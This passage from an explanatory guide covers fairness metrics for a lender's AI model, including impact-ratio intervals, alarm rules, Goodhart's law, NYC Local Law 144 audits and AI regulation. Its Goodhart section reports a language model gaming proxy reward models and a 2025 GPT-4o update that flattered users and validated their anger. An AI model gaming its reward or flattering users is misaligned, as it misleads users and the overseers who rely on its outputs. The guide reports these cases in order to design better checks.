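interval = 0.75/1.041 to 0.75 × 1.041 = 0.72 to 0.78

The whole interval is below 0.8, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

Now take an ordinary month after launch, with 180 applicants in group A and 120 in group B. The model approves 108 and 54 of them, so the rates and the ratio are exactly the same:

standard error = √(0.40/108 + 0.55/54) = 0.118

e^(1.96 × 0.118) = 1.26

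interval = 0.75/1.26 to 0.75 × 1.26 = about 0.60 to 0.95

This month's figures are consistent with a model that approves group B at three fifths of group A's rate and with one that treats the groups almost alike, so they don't show whether the ratio of approval rates is below 0.8. If the ratio stayed at 0.75, it would take 13 months of decisions at this volume to produce an interval entirely below 0.8.

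The same caution applies to the letters. A score of 70% among 200 applicants could come from a true share as low as 64%. If management wants to be confident that the true share is at least 70%, it should require a score of about 76% and set that threshold before the test.

### An alarm rule

Raising an alarm whenever the monthly ratio falls below 0.8 would produce so many false alarms that staff would learn to ignore them. If the true ratio were 0.90, with 300 applicants a month, the rule would still raise an alarm in about 13% of months, and at least once in roughly four years out of five.

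Another problem is that the lender's model was already below 0.8 in the test. Management accepted this because fewer people in group B repay. An alarm set at 0.8 would therefore go off almost constantly, so the lender also needs a lower threshold that shows when the gap is too large for the difference in repayment to justify.

The base rates supply one, the ratio of 0.71 that a model would have if it predicted repayment perfectly. If a model makes mistakes but makes them equally often in both groups, the ratio moves closer to 1. A true ratio below 0.71 therefore means that the difference in repayment can't be the whole explanation. The rule could then be:

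| How often | Decisions included | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | The past month | The whole interval is below 0.71 | Someone reads that month's refusals in group B within a week |
| Quarterly | The past 12 months | The ratio is below 0.71 | Management finds the cause within 60 days or stops using the model for automatic refusals |
| Yearly | The past 12 months | Any part of the interval is below 0.8 | Management justifies the gap again in writing, using new repayment data, or changes the model or loan terms |

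The monthly check catches only sudden failures. If the model approved 108 people in group A as usual, approvals in group B would have to fall from 54 to 38 to trigger it. The quarterly check is more sensitive, but if the true ratio stayed at 0.75, a full year's figure would fall below 0.71 by chance about 5% of the time. That false alarm rate is tolerable when the immediate consequence is an investigation.

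The yearly check puts the burden of proof on the lender. A lender with 3,600 applicants a year must justify the gap until its ratio reaches roughly 0.85. If an alarm required the whole interval to be below 0.8, a small lender could avoid it for years just because it had few applicants.

After a change to the model, the lender should start the 12 months again, because a year of old decisions can hide a fault in the new version. It should also check whether the base rates have changed, since the 0.71 depends on them. The intervals account only for random variation, so they would be just as narrow if a tenth of the group labels were wrong.

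### How metrics go wrong once they matter

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The lender's impact ratio could reach 0.80 without one extra loan. If staff discouraged 250 people in group B from applying, all of whom the model would have refused, the group's approval rate would rise from 1,800/4,000 (45%) to 1,800/3,750 (48%). Nobody would have to falsify anything, and the staff might believe they were sparing people a pointless application. The lender can guard against this by tracking how many people in each group start an application.

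Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated the effect in AI training in 2022. They used one reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained a language model to score well on the imitations, its score on the original model rose and then fell, while its score on the imitations kept rising. A proxy that works under light pressure can therefore fail when the pressure increases, so a successful pilot doesn't prove that a KPI will stay reliable once bonuses depend on it.

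In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later judged that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version praised bad ideas and validated users' anger. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and withdrew it within days. It then promised that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the figures looked good. The lender could give whoever reads its sampled letters the same power to block a launch.

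Organisations can also mislead by choosing the most flattering measure or version. That same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from that year, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. Even so, if 27 variants are equally good, luck alone will put the best score about two standard errors above the true level.

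*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalent in fairness testing "discrimination-hacking", where auditors pick the data or model that makes the disparity look smallest. The usual remedy is to name the measure, the data and the model version in advance and then publish every result. The lender has already named these in advance for its fairness measures.

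Tying bonuses to the incident count gives staff another reason not to report problems. The Working Group asks how likely an employee is to report a problem when the report would lower her own bonus, her colleagues' and her boss's. The count would then fall because staff were reporting less, which would look like an improvement. The lender could instead reward staff for how quickly they correct the mistakes that come to light, and have the audit team check a random sample of files. If the audit finds 50 wrong entries and staff had reported only five of them, the lender has a reporting problem, however low the incident count is.

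None of these remedies is permanent. People adapt to a second measure as they did to the first, particularly if it also affects their pay, so it helps to keep at least one check out of the bonus scheme. For the letters, this could be a few long interviews each year about what applicants did next. If letter writers raised the main score by printing the reason in bold at the top, the interviews would show whether applicants had understood it or just copied it out.

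### New York City's test of a mandated metric

The impact ratio has had a public trial. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains what employers have to publish:

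- the date of the latest audit and the date they began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of applicants in each category of sex and race or ethnicity, and in combinations of the two;
- the selection rate and impact ratio for each category;
- the number of people whose category is unknown.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

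Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one whose tool has a ratio of 0.95, and the law requires neither to act on the result, though the Department points out that other laws against discrimination still apply. This design is defensible because a legal minimum of 0.8 would encourage firms to aim for exactly 0.8, while publication lets applicants, journalists and regulators draw their own conclusions. But the design works only if employers publish the figures and the figures are meaningful.

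*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

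Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller set of reports behind *Null Compliance*, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. These findings are closer than they look, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for each of the 13 distinct reports in that set to contain one. An employer can therefore make its results sound better or worse by choosing which to count.

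Many of the figures were also unreliable. Some auditors used artificial test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how much came from the company that posted the audit. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate.

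The biggest gap was in group data, which was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected and x applicants have no recorded group, then in the extreme case where all x belong to that group, its selection rate is somewhere between:

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

If 50 of a group's 100 known applicants are selected and another 60 applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. When this method was applied to the published ratios, 70% of them could have been below 0.8. That figure deliberately assumes the worst case. If the unknown applicants have a similar mix of groups to the known ones, the share falls to 28%, which is still too high to treat the published ratios as settled. The lender should calculate these bounds for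 its own ratio and publish the number of applicants with no recorded group next to it.

Complaint counts can mislead when complaints get lost, as may have happened with the city's enforcement of the law. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led the Department, told a City Council committee that it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga added that the Department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job when the law passed. Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors had made test calls to the city's hotline about these tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk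 for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day.

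The political climate has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a Department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm now advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but employers could still meet the law's requirements with pooled data and ratios that nobody has to act on.

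### What standards and laws require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under the measure function, an organisation starts with the most significant risks it has identified, chooses metrics for them and documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. Documenting unmeasured risks is easy to skip but very useful, because the lender would have to write down that it has no good measure of respect.

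Under MEASURE, organisations should also regularly assess whether their metrics are still appropriate, taking into account reports of errors and effects on communities. People who didn't build the system should take part in these assessments, and users should have a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. The framework sets no thresholds, so the lender could follow all of it and still have to justify its 70% threshold.

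ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The World Economic Forum recommends it as one way to bring about organisational change. A company that follows it sets objectives for AI, measurable where feasible, and decides who is responsible, when the work is due and how to evaluate the results. It also decides what to monitor, how and how often, and holds internal audits and management reviews. These are close to the entries in the lender's KPI table. An outside body can certify a company against the standard, but the certificate covers only the management system. It is therefore evidence of work in the Working Group's sense and does not show that a particular model treats people fairly.

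The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems such as the lender's model. Developers will have to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test their systems against them. They will also need a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after launch, throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it too, and tell the developer about risks. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties, though financial firms can meet some of them through the rules they already follow. Developers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

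None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The lender would be unwise to wait until the duties apply to start collecting data, because it needs about a year of decisions before its impact ratio is meaningful, and learning who repays takes longer.

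### When to change or drop a metric

A review date is of little use if the only question at the review is whether the figure went up. The owner should also have to show that the metric still deserves its place. Some signs that it doesn't are fairly clear:

- It has stopped moving, like the share of refusals sent with reasons.
- It has parted company with an independent check. If understanding rises from 42% to 75% but interviews find applicants as confused as before, the letter writers have probably learned to pass the test.
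- Nobody has made a decision because of it for a year or two.
- The system, the applicants or the law has changed. If the lender starts offering mortgages, for example, it should reconsider equalised odds.
- It does harm, for instance by giving staff a reason to discourage applications.

A bad result is not a valid reason to replace a metric. People are most tempted to replace one just after an embarrassing result, so the person whose results it measures shouldn't have the final say. The lender should consult the audit team and the applicants who helped set the threshold, and record the reason for the change.

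As with a revised checklist, it should then run the old and new metrics side by side for at least one review, with the same people scoring both, unlike in the PRISMA pilot. The old results should also stay public. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors in New York often posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, erasing the earlier figures. They recommend that future laws require employers to keep every past audit available and send a copy to the regulator.

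Thresholds need the same protection. If the lender reaches 70% and raises the target to 80%, it should announce the change, or next year's 76% will look like a failure. If it lowers the target to 60% because 70% proved too expensive, it should tell the applicants who agreed to the original figure before they read about it in a report.
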